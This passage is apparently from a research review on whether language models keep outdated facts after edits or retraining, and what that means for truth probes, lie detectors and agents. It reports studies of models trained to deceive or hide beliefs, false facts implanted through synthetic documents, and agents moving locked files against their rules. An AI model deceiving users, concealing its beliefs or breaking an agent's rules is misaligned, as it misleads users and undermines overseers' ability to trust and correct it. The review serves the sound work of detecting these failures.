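The prefix also made unedited models more accurate, raising the average share of correct continuations across all settings from 35.8% to 55.1%. Baser and colleagues suggest that the prefix gives access to facts that a model contains but doesn't normally retrieve. It might also teach the model to complete an unfinished sentence with a short factual answer, since every training example rewards that. Either way, its effect isn't specific to superseded facts, and in CounterFact a general gain in accuracy counts as recovery.

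In MEMIT-edited models, the prefix changed the subject's key, which reduced the edit's contribution in the edited layers by 82% in GPT-2 XL, 87% in GPT-J and 64% in Llama. The old answer became more likely again in the later layers, at about the same depth as in the unedited model. But the edit's contribution fell by a similar amount for facts that the prefix failed to recover, so weakening the edit is not enough on its own to bring back the old answer.

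### Does recovery prove storage?

If an edited model can be made to say "Seattle" again, the word could have come from several sources. Meng and colleagues relayed a warning that prompts built from known facts, though meant to test what a model knows, may teach it new facts.

Testing on new facts rules out the possibility that the recovery method just memorises each answer. The text prefix also has too little capacity to store a thousand answers, since its 16 tokens, each chosen from GPT-2 XL's vocabulary of about 50,000, can hold at most about 250 bits. But a prefix or mask could still favour common answers, which new facts often share with the training set. It could also encourage a model to guess from clues in the question, such as a person's name when the question is about their native language. Holmov and colleagues' test on new kinds of fact makes a bias towards common answers a less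 likely explanation, but a model can guess from names there too.

Another possibility is that the method relies on the trace left by the edit itself. Baser and colleagues found that a prefix trained on one editing method usually worked on others, restoring 74% to 83% of predictions. However, their five methods all compute keys and values as MEMIT does and change the same layers, so a prefix that disables one could well disable the rest. ROME's trace may even contain the old answer, because its correction subtracts the old output, W k*.

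A stronger control would use two copies of one model. Researchers would train the first on the claim that an invented person, Mira Volk, was born in Lima, and the second on the claim that she was born in Oslo. They would then edit her birthplace to Cairo in both copies and apply the same recovery method, trained on facts about other people. If the method recovered Lima from the first copy and Oslo from the second, the difference could only have come from the weights. If it produced the same city from both, it would not be recovering the original birthplace. A third copy, never trained on a birthplace for her, would show how often the method produces a plausible city when there is nothing to recover.

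Comparing the same two copies could show whether the old fact still affects the model's output in ordinary use. It does if the first copy gives Lima a higher probability than the second, with no prefix or mask. Recovering the old fact can't establish this, because a method that switches off the edit shows what the model would do without it. Baser and colleagues caution that recovery also doesn't show that the old knowledge remains intact in any particular internal representation.

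Even without such a control, the evidence makes complete removal unlikely. Methods that change weights, change inputs or only read hidden states all recover many old answers, and the mathematics of a local edit gives a reason to expect this. The fraction of old facts that survives is much less certain. The experiments cover only direct edits to the weight matrices of open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Further training on synthetic documents that state the new fact may have different effects.

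### What a success score guarantees

An efficacy score of 100% means that the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on every test prompt. A high generalization score means that the same was true for most of the paraphrases the researchers tried. If a company edits its chatbot to name the new chief executive, these tests cover most of the questions customers will ask, but a customer who mentions the predecessor may still get the old name.

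Weight edits are far less useful to someone who wants a home address removed from a model. The edited model could stop giving the address when asked directly but still have it among 20 candidates in a middle layer. To test whether the address has been removed, people with access to the weights need to search for it and compare the edited model with one that never learned it.

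## Does further training or a correcting document replace an old fact?

Putting a news article in the prompt, or training the model further on texts that mention the successor, can get a chatbot to name a company's new chief executive without directly editing its weights. The model can go back to the old name when the article is removed, because the article doesn't change the weights. Further training does, but like a direct edit, it mainly rewards the model for making the new name likely.

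### When a document contradicts the weights

Models usually follow a document that contradicts what they learned in training. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models gave the document's answer at least 94% of the time when shown a single contradicting text. This doesn't prove that they accept the correction, because any extra text can displace a learned answer. The paper cites a 2024 study in which six models, after reading a passage, disregarded answers they knew in over 60% of cases, even when the passage was irrelevant.

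The old fact can also affect the answer while the document is present. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models did worse when a document contradicted their stored knowledge, even when told to rely only on the document. They still used the document when told to ignore it. They relied more on stored knowledge when the document was less plausible.

No fixed set of attention heads seems to determine whether a model answers from the document or from memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes evidence that heads promoting the document's answer can switch to promoting the memorised one when the conflict changes slightly.

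### Are changeable facts harder to override?

Facts that change over time leave conflicting answers in a model's training data, which might make those facts easier or harder to override. Two benchmarks from 2024 led to opposite conclusions, and Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, reran both to find out why.

The first, DYNAMICQA, gives a model a Wikipedia passage in which a substitute has replaced the right answer. It samples several answers with and without the passage, groups them by meaning, and compares the groups:

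persuasion = average of KL(group without passage, group with passage)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The second benchmark, MULAN, presents the substitute in a sentence starting with "Imagine that" and measures how often the model then gives it as the answer.

Both original results held up. Dey and colleagues then applied each method to the other benchmark's facts. The table shows how often Llama 2 Chat adopted the substitute:

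| Facts | Method | Static facts | Changeable facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DYNAMICQA | DYNAMICQA | 72.5% | 57.7% |
| DYNAMICQA | MULAN | 44.3% | 26.6% |
| MULAN | MULAN | 38.7% | 52.4% |
| MULAN | DYNAMICQA | 70.4% | 79.5% |

The direction of the result depends on the facts, not the method. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how each benchmark identifies changeable facts. DYNAMICQA uses the number of Wikipedia edits. Of its 2,495 changeable facts, 1,369 have an edit count of two, compared with one for static facts, and the extra edit could be a correction. Some of its questions ask who directed a film, which doesn't normally change. MULAN selects relations that can have different answers at different times.

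MULAN's facts are therefore better suited to the question, but its conclusion doesn't hold for every model. Among three sizes of Gemma 3, changeable facts were clearly easier to override only in the 4-billion-parameter model. The other two showed almost no difference.

Neither benchmark tests a real update. The substitutes are wrong answers, so a model that keeps its original answer may be behaving correctly, and the phrase "Imagine that" presents the substitute as hypothetical.

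### Three ways to implant a fact

Repeating a new fact on request is a weak sign that a model has adopted it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, therefore tested whether implanted facts behave like knowledge from ordinary training. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using three methods:

- For prompting, they had a Claude model write 20 persuasive system prompts and kept the most effective one.
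- For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, after breaking each fact's background story into single-sentence claims.
- For synthetic-document training, a language model wrote 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents set in a world where the fact is true. Llama then trained on these together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers tested whether it generalised by asking for things like code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. AlphaEdit mostly failed to make models use the false temperature in such tasks, while prompting and synthetic documents both succeeded. The main exceptions were facts that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

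Training on paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but much less well for indirect ones. A model trained only on rewordings of "the new chief executive is Smith" might therefore name Smith when asked but still rely on the old fact in related tasks.

The researchers then challenged the implanted facts by telling the model that its recent training had included something false, asking it to find errors in a text that stated the fact, and having another model argue against the fact for four turns. The model often abandoned facts implanted by prompting, but it kept most facts implanted through synthetic documents, except some that contradicted basic knowledge. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens in Qwen3 32B, made little difference.

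The old fact can remain available even when the model retains the new one. In one reasoning trace, Qwen described 350°F as common advice and then chose 450°F. The model trained on the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

### Where implanted facts resemble real knowledge

Slocum and colleagues also trained a truth probe on general knowledge to distinguish statements a model represents as true from those it represents as false, then applied it to statements of the implanted and original facts. After either prompting or synthetic-document training, the probe usually classified the implanted statement as true and the original as false, except, again, for the most blatant falsehoods.

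This suggests that the two statements have swapped status, but it doesn't show that the old value is gone. The probed statement already contains "350°F", so the probe can't test whether the model would still link cakes to that temperature if the text didn't mention it.

A stricter test used Llama 3.1 8B with 20 false and 20 true implanted facts, plus 20 that the researchers hadn't implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each fact. The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all the invented events dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five dated shortly before.

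The implanted facts that most resembled real knowledge therefore had the least old information to replace. The model had no old value for events after its training data ended. The three earlier events are better evidence of replacement, but they concern recent news, which a model may have learned little about.

Detecting an implanted fact doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents expressed surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected a trace of that wording.

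Training on false facts can also affect how a model represents unrelated statements. In Llama 3 8B, a truth probe scored true statements 0.88 higher than false ones on average. After training on one of three false facts, the gap fell to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on ordinary dialogue didn't narrow it, but training on mathematical reasoning reduced it to 0.75, so falsehood may not be the only cause.

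The standard truth probe classified false facts in the prompt as true, but another measure gave a different result. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put a false fact in a labelled section of Qwen3-8B's prompt. They used a Jacobian lens, the tool Wang and Reid had applied to Mamba, to look for words such as "false" and "incorrect" in the middle layers. These words were much more prominent than when the prompt contained no fact. The two studies used different models, prompts and measurements, so it's unclear which difference explains the results.

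Sutradhar and Roger then trained Qwen on documents about thousands of facts, with each document's fact stated before it in the labelled section. They tested it on new false facts and counted the answers that used the fact without citing the prompt. On simple questions, the share of such answers rose from 9% before training to 65% with 100 training facts and 86% with 10,000. Words for falsehood also mostly disappeared from the middle layers. How a model treats a correcting document therefore depends partly on its training. But they used the lens to look for words about falsehood, not for the old answers, so the model could still have represented those answers.

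### Training a replacement into the weights

Most implanted facts in these experiments are false claims rather than updates to something the model learned earlier in the same experiment. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested replacement more directly. They taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as which drug cures a made-up disease, using ten sentences per fact. They then changed the answer in every sentence and continued training.

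The models switched almost completely to the new drug when asked for the cure, but when asked whether a particular drug was the cure, they said yes to both the old one and the new one. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state and point out that the new sentences never say the old answer is wrong. News articles often don't say this either. After an update, a chatbot could name the new chief executive but also agree with a customer who names the predecessor.

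Accepting two cures for a disease isn't necessarily contradictory, because a disease can have more than one. A stricter test would use only facts that have one answer at a time, such as who holds an office.

A model can also still give old answers to open questions after an update. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) compared methods for a single update of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. On reworded CounterFact questions, the model gave the old answer 9.8% of the time after LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the weights, and 8.6% after MEMIT. The paper's own method, CoRSA, reduced this to 1.3%.

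### When old and new answers compete in training

Real training data often contains both old and new answers. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on texts about 52 well-known facts, such as that the cheetah is the fastest animal. The texts gave either the right answer or a plausible wrong one, and the researchers varied the mix of the two.

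When 10% of the texts were wrong, the models preferred the wrong answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to between 27% and 33% when half the texts were wrong, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were. With equal numbers of right and wrong texts, the earlier training apparently still gave the right answer an advantage. For a given fact, the models' preference often stayed stable for a while and then switched abruptly.

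The researchers used the logit lens to see where the wrong answer took over. On average, the change was concentrated in the late layers, starting around layer 25 of 36 in the 3-billion-parameter model. For the fastest animal, "cheetah" scored higher than "tiger" until layer 26. This suggests that the old fact can remain in the intermediate layers after the final answer has changed, though for other facts the wrong answer took over as early as layer 9.

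Copying a late-layer hidden state from the original model into the retrained one restored the right preference in up to 56.8% of cases. This is weaker evidence that the old fact survived, because the copied state came from a model that could still give the answer.

Churina and colleagues conclude that the training overwrites specific facts. The results from the early layers could also fit partial overwriting, and the later results may also reflect general damage to the models. After more than 1,000 training steps, the models often fell into repetitive loops when asked to justify the wrong answers.

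### Traces of facts that a model no longer gives

A model can stop giving a fact even when no later text contradicts it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty unrelated invented facts, one after another. One version of the training repeated each fact in two fixed formats, and the other used 24 varied examples. After the last fact, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19 facts with repetitive training and 46% with varied training.

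Training the model on varied rather than repetitive examples of ten later facts raised its accuracy on an earlier fact by 37.6 percentage points on average. Varying the examples of the earlier fact had no clear effect. Repetitive training also changed the weights more, which may explain part of the difference in accuracy.

O'Neill and colleagues then looked for traces of the facts that the model could no longer give. For each fact, they measured how much of the initial gain in the log-probability of a sentence stating it was left:

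retained gain = (log P now − log P before learning) / (log P just after learning − log P before learning)

After repetitive training, the model failed every question about a fact in 54 cases across three runs. The median retained gain in these cases was 69%. Of the 327 wrong answers, 225 contained material from facts learned later.

The 69% doesn't mean that the model retained 69% of each fact, because a sentence's probability can rise when the model has learned only part of what it says. For example, one sentence says that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10°C. Its probability would also rise if the model had learned only that Zorvathine is a metal. Comparing it with the same sentence containing a different temperature would help test whether the model had retained the specific fact. The researchers caution that they haven't shown the forgotten answers to be recoverable.

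### Why behaviour can change before representations

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* suggests why such traces survive. Its small transformers first learned an artificial grammar in which each symbol has several interchangeable expansions, a little like synonyms. After further training with only half of these expansions, the models quickly stopped producing the others but still interpreted them correctly in the input. The representations behind this ability began to deteriorate only after orders of magnitude more training.

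The researchers attribute the two speeds to two kinds of weight change. Learning to avoid an expansion pushes the weights consistently in one direction. Once the model has stopped using it, the remaining updates are mostly random with respect to the old representation, and they gradually wear it away. With the Adam optimiser, each update has a size of about η, the learning rate. After t steps, the total change is therefore roughly

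consistent updates: η · t

random updates: η · √t

The number of steps needed for a given amount of change is proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second, where η is the learning rate. If the learning rate is ten times lower, the model should take about ten times as many steps to stop using an expansion, but about a hundred times as many to lose its representation. Experiments with three learning rates fitted these predictions. The researchers could delay or prevent the slow loss by pulling the weights back towards their earlier values.

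A model trained on English and French behaved similarly when further training used only English. It stopped producing French well before 100 steps, but its representations of French deteriorated only after that. If training on French resumed before that point, the model recovered the language immediately.

A brief update could therefore change a model's answers long before it erases the older knowledge stored in it. But in these main experiments, the training data became narrower without giving new answers to old questions. An update that replaces one chief executive with another pushes the model towards a conflicting answer, so training could unfold differently.

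### Keeping old facts as history

An old fact in the weights can still be the right answer to some questions, such as who headed a government in 2010. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) trained models on questions about both the old and new periods. When the question specified the period, models trained with the paper's new method scored 0.954 on old facts, compared with 0.782 after ordinary further training and at most 0.303 after direct editing.

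Models may lose a fact's past values if their later training doesn't cover them. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) continued training Gemma 2 9B on real facts that change over time and included some questions about past years. For changing facts that these questions didn't cover, the model lost about 25% of the past-year answers it had previously got right. Facts from other sources didn't show this drop.

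### Does a model record when it learned a fact?

If a model's hidden states encoded which of two conflicting facts it learned later, it could answer with that one without losing the other. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, looked for information about training order in the hidden states of Llama 3.2 1B. They trained the model in six stages, each with facts about a different group of historical people, whose names they had replaced with random strings. The average hidden states for the six groups lay roughly along a line, in the order of training.

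A linear probe could tell people from the first and last stages apart with over 90% accuracy, including people it hadn't been trained on. Training the model again on an earlier group moved that group to the most recent end of the line. When the researchers then trained the model on all six groups mixed for 30 passes through the data, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, still above the 50% expected by chance. Differences in the size of the hidden states or the model's confidence didn't fully explain the signal.

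The model can also learn to report in which training stage it encountered a name. After Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained it to do this in a two-stage version of the experiment, it was right 79.8% of the time for names that hadn't appeared in this extra training.

These results mostly concern when the model learned about a person, not when it learned a specific fact. A company that changes its chief executive appears in both the old and the new training data, so a signal attached to its name wouldn't indicate which executive is current. In a test closer to this case, the same people appeared in both training stages but with different questions, such as when they were born or what they did. A probe could identify which stage a question came from only about 60% of the time, and this signal disappeared after mixed training.

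Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't claim that models use the signal when answering ordinary questions, and they leave conflicting facts to future research. To test whether models use it, researchers could train one copy of a model to believe that an invented person works for one company and then for another, and train a second copy in the reverse order. They could then use facts about other people to find the direction that marks newer facts, remove it from the hidden states, and check whether both copies lose some of their preference for the later employer. If the preference didn't change, the models might simply be favouring the answer that their latest training strengthened.

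## What do coexisting old and new facts mean for lie detection?

If a model carries both an old and a new fact, it is hard to say which one it believes. This is a problem for lie detection because recent work counts a model as lying when it states something it believes to be false (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*).

Suppose a model reads that Anna moved the key from the drawer to the safe, but it tells a user the key is in the drawer. The answer is a lie if the model believes the key is in the safe, but a stale mistake (an old-value error that isn't a lie) if it has mixed up the two places.

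A probe that can read the correct fact from a model's representations isn't enough to show that the model's wrong answer is a lie. In the preference conversations from *When Context Changes*, a probe could usually read the current value even when the model answered with an old one. A detector that only compared the probe's reading with the answer would count those errors as lies.

### Four reasons to answer "drawer"

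A truth probe might react differently depending on why the model mentions the drawer. The last column gives predictions, not results:

| Case | What the model writes | Is it a lie? | What a truth probe might show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale mistake | "The key is in the drawer" | No | True if the old value has prevailed inside the model, false if the probe picks up the current one |
| Lie | "The key is in the drawer" | Yes | False if the probe tracks truth, true if it tracks the answer that the instructions call for |
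| Report of the past | "The key was in the drawer" | No | True, unless the probe ignores the tense |
| Another character's view | "It's in the drawer", written as Ben, who missed the move | Not by Ben's beliefs | True or false, depending on whose beliefs the probe follows |

Researchers' working definitions don't always separate lies from mistakes based on outdated facts. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses Liars' Bench, a dataset of honest and dishonest replies in which a reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. The definition needs the first condition because a model that gives an outdated answer may also get the same question right at other times.

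In their own tests, von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's default belief, meaning the answer it consistently gives as an ordinary assistant. They check for consistency by sampling five answers. If all five were "safe" and a sixth was "drawer", the sixth would count as a lie whatever had caused it. They use this broad definition because the user receives the same false information regardless of the cause.

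*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a model lies only if it believes the opposite of its statement in the same context where it makes the statement. This definition excludes mistakes caused by outdated facts, but it is harder to apply.

### Belief as something a model uses

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue that even an accurate probe may not reveal what a model believes. They imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate, but the uncle doesn't believe them, because he buys shares according to his own predictions. Similarly, a probe could extract "safe" from a model's hidden states while the model relied on "drawer".

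One reply is to define belief partly by how the model uses a representation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes that a representation is more belief-like the better it meets four conditions: it is accurate on subjects the model should know about, is coherent, works the same way across subjects, and guides what the model does.

A model that believes the key is in the safe should therefore say that it is there, deny that it is in the drawer, and open the safe when it needs the key. The model also needs the old value to work out where Ben will look, so using the word "drawer" isn't enough to show that it believes the key is still there. Some models may have no settled belief to lie about. For example, the models that Davidson and colleagues updated accepted both the old cure and the new one, so they might fail the coherence condition.

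Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, found a signal that does affect what models do. They studied retraction, in which a model takes back a wrong answer without being prompted. They used only wrong answers that the model contradicted when asked another question. For example, a model may name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, but give a different birthplace when asked where she was born. Yang and Jia then let the model continue writing after its wrong answer. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters took back between 1.5% and 26% of these answers.

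A linear probe trained on right and wrong answers from other datasets predicted these retractions better than it predicted whether the answers were correct. While answering, the models apparently represented many of their wrong answers as right, even though they had the knowledge to reject them.

Yang and Jia also changed the hidden states at the end of each answer. Pushing these states towards "wrong" made the models retract more than 70% of their answers, including correct ones, while pushing them towards "right" almost eliminated retractions. Part of the effect came from changing whether the model kept writing after its answer. On one dataset, Llama 3.1 8B normally stopped right after 74% of its answers, but this fell to 0.2% when its hidden states were pushed towards "wrong".

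A stale mistake could work the same way. The model might represent "drawer" as right while answering, even though another question would lead it to answer "safe". A probe for this momentary belief would then correctly classify the answer as a mistake. But the study included neither lies nor narrated updates, so it doesn't show whether the probe could distinguish lies from stale mistakes.

### What truth probes learn from timeless facts

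Researchers train truth probes on statements labelled true or false, using the model's hidden state at or near the end of each statement. One collection that Levinstein and Herrmann examined has 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and general science. Examples include "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country."

Researchers need statements that the model has probably learned and that can be labelled true or false beyond dispute. This favours facts that rarely or never change. A statement like "The key is in the drawer" can't be labelled without a text that gives the key's location, and the label changes if a character later moves the key.

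In a collection of true and false statements, many other properties coincide with truth. Levinstein and Herrmann's examples include being commonly believed and being easy to verify online. For outdated facts, the most troublesome property may be having been true at some point. A timeless statement that was ever true is still true, so a probe trained only on timeless statements could be detecting either "true now" or "once true". These properties differ only when a fact changes.

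Levinstein and Herrmann showed that a probe can seem accurate but have learned the wrong property. Their probes on LLaMA 30B classified 81–83% of general science statements correctly, but only 37–41% of negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." Adding the original science statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated science statements to only 53–60%.

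### When the truth seems to disappear

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates a similar ambiguity with a simple game. The prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it gave the rival the false value in every trial evaluated.

A probe trained to read the secret value only from conversations with the ally can't distinguish two possible targets: the true value and the answer the game calls for. The two are always the same with the ally and always opposite with the rival. On conversations with the rival, therefore,

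AUROC for the true value = 1 − AUROC for the required answer

AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random example of one class above a random example of the other. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair the wrong way round.

At the final layer, the probe's average score for the true value was 0.006, but a probe trained on conversations with both the ally and the rival scored 1.000 on the same hidden states. The first probe's low score is therefore not enough to conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

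The second probe had an advantage because it was trained on about twice as much data, including labelled examples with the rival. It may also have read a retained copy of the value stated in the prompt, just as a probe for "drawer" may detect only that the word has appeared. In another version, where the models had to infer the value by comparing two numbers, the value became readable only in deeper layers. However, none of the models deceived reliably in that version.

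The high score also did not show that the model used the value. In the reward-trained Gemma model, pushing the hidden states along the second probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

For outdated facts, a similar remedy would be to add texts with updates to the probe's training data, so that the data includes statements that were once true but are now false. Without them, the probe might give "The key is in the drawer" a high score just because the statement used to be true.

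### Readings that flip during a conversation

A probe can also work well at the start of a conversation and give the opposite reading later. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this mainly on Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with each answer in turn, and trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the word "Yes" or "No". They then measured

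margin = sum over questions of (score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer)

A negative margin means that, overall, the probe scores the non-factual answers higher.

The margin became negative when the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two reversed answers. The probe might have been tracking which answer the prompt called for, so the researchers added opposite-day examples to its training data.

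They then replayed a scripted conversation in which the assistant talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The margin stayed positive for basic science questions but became negative for questions about chakras. The accuracy of the model's own answers also fell, from 77.8% to 0% on chakra questions and from 99% to 95% on general facts.

In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the reading flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. A story about a civilisation inside the sun, presented as fiction, had very little effect. Lampinen and colleagues therefore think the flips reflect the role a model is playing rather than a deeper change in what it knows or believes.

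After a real update, however, the probe's reading should flip. For example, "The key is in the drawer" becomes false once Anna moves the key. In the chakra conversation, the facts hadn't changed, so the flip made the probe wrong. A detector therefore can't use a flip alone to determine whether a conversation has reported new facts or led the model to play a role.

### Characters with outdated beliefs

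Role-play can also make a model repeat claims that science has since abandoned. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested 15 historical characters. One outdated claim for Darwin was that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether.

Researchers scaled a truth probe's scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. Training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in each character's voice raised the score of that character's outdated claims by only 0.05, to 0.43. Claims that were accepted in the character's time and are still true scored 0.86. When challenged, the model defended 14.2% of the outdated claims and often retracted the others while staying in character. More intensive character training raised the probe score by 0.124, and the model then defended 62.3% of the claims.

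So a model can fluently assert an outdated claim without representing it as clearly true. A score of 0.43 doesn't mark the claim as clearly false either, but similar false claims that the characters would have rejected scored almost as high, so the middling score doesn't show that the model has a special representation for facts people once believed. Sturgeon and colleagues also caution that truth probes may track how plausible a statement sounds.

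The stress test by von Klinski and colleagues used falsehoods that models had produced themselves. Three models generated 8,916 responses, either as an ordinary assistant or as one of 15 characters, such as a medieval physician or a conspiracy theorist. The responses had different system prompts, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. To prevent this, the researchers also placed the true and false answers after the same character prompt.

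A further test set truth against obedience. For example, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The right answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, while the wrong one, "[11]", followed it. The table gives AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B:

| What researchers trained the probe on | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
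| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe: facts, plus questions with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Some earlier probes had apparently learned to detect obedience as well as truth, or instead of it. The new probe does much better because its training data separate the two. But its training facts are still timeless ones about cities, translations and chemical symbols, so these results don't show whether it detects what is true now or what was once true.

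### Checking the belief before calling it a lie

To test a lie detector, researchers need examples of lies, so they first have to establish what a model believes. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is circular, because establishing the belief is already a form of lie detection. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively, and found limited evidence that most of these models believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to deny something may just have learned to produce the denial.

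They therefore trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs show up in their written reasoning. One model believes the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly. The researchers discarded any response without a clear sign of the belief in the reasoning. They also checked whether the belief affected new tasks. On average, the gender models showed the intended belief in 60% of these tasks when based on Qwen 3.5 27B and 78% when based on Qwen 3.6 27B.

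The detectors did much worse on these models than on models simply told to lie. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it does not flag. For a probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions, the median fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. For a probe that reads the answer to "Did you lie?", it fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A separate language model that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only responses whose reasoning revealed the belief.

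The same check could help with outdated facts. If the model writes in its reasoning that the key is in the safe and that its answer should mislead the user, "drawer" is probably a lie. If it writes that the key is in the drawer, the answer is probably a mistake based on the outdated fact. The method doesn't help when a model answers without reasoning, and written reasoning doesn't always reflect the computation behind the answer.

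### When mistakes outnumber lies

Balanced accuracy gives lies and honest answers equal weight, however rare the lies are. In practice, stale mistakes could greatly outnumber lies. Take an invented example in which a model makes 1,000 statements. Ten are lies, 50 are stale mistakes, and 940 are correct. A detector flags nine of the lies, 15 of the mistakes and none of the correct statements. The share of its flags that are right is

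9 / (9 + 15) = 37.5%

The detector catches 90% of the lies and does not flag 975 of the 990 other statements, or 98.5%. Its balanced accuracy is therefore about 94%, even though most of its flags are wrong. If the test had included only lies and correct statements, every flag would have been right.

False alarms on correct statements would further lower the share of flags that are right. Cooney and colleagues chose thresholds at which their probes flagged 1% of ordinary replies. At that rate, the 940 correct statements would add about nine false alarms, and the share would fall to about 27%.

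How much this matters depends on what the detector is for. In the original example, all 24 flagged statements are false, so the detector would still be useful for finding statements to correct. But its flags would be poor evidence that the model is deceiving users. Someone who treated every flag as a lie might try to train deception out of a model whose main problem is keeping track of changes.

None of these studies tests a detector on a text in which a stated fact changes. Such a test could use long texts in which Anna moves the key several times. Researchers would collect cases where the model mistakenly gives an old location, and cases where it lies because it was instructed to mislead a thief. They would also include true statements about where the key used to be and where Ben thinks it is.

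The drawer should be the current place in half of the texts and an old one in the other half, so that the detector cannot rely on the word itself. Each prompt should also appear with both a true and a false answer, or the detector could succeed by recognising the instruction to lie. The most informative comparison would then be between lies and mistakes based on outdated information that give the same false answer, because a detector of falsehoods would flag both, while a lie detector should flag only the lies.

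## How do outdated facts affect agents that act in a changing environment?

A language model works as an agent when it issues commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. Its environment keeps changing through its own actions and those of people and other programs. If the agent relies on an outdated fact, it may delete the wrong file or pay the wrong bill before anyone can correct it.

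### Locks that change in the background

Mouseli and Moayedi tested this in a small file system with three log files and a report, each either locked or unlocked. The agent had to move every unlocked log file to an archive, leave locked files alone, and make sure the report was locked at the end. It issued one command per turn, for up to eight turns.

The opening message listed the state of every lock. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job toggled one lock at random, and a notice identified the file but not its new state. If the opening message lists a file as unlocked and the job toggles it once, "unlocked" becomes the old value, but the text doesn't show that the file is now locked. The agent has to work this out from the history or use a turn to check. All earlier commands and notices stay in the prompt, so a simple program can always recover the right state.

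The researchers ran two open models, Qwen3-8B, which is a standard transformer, and the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B. They measured

violation rate = attempts to move or delete a locked file / attempts to move or delete any file not yet archived

| | Violation rate, Qwen3-8B | Violation rate, Qwen3.5-9B | Tasks completed, Qwen3-8B | Tasks completed, Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 22.8% | 15.2% | 44% | 35% |
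| Reasoning each turn, only past commands kept | 1.9% | 4.8% | 76% | 53% |
| Reasoning each turn, past replies also kept | 2.3% | 3.7% | 74% | 53% |
| Reasoning each turn, past reasoning also kept | 1.4% | 3.4% | 76% | 65% |

Deleting earlier reasoning hardly changed the violation rate, so most of the benefit came from reasoning at the current turn. Keeping earlier reasoning helped more in sixteen-turn episodes, where it lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

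The 22.8% is not a rate of old-value errors, though. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B committed 112 violations on log files, and in 106 of them it tried to move the file even though the last value stated in its prompt, "locked", was still correct. No agent broke the rule before the first toggle, so the changes may have disturbed how the models used unchanged facts, but Mouseli and Moayedi didn't test this.

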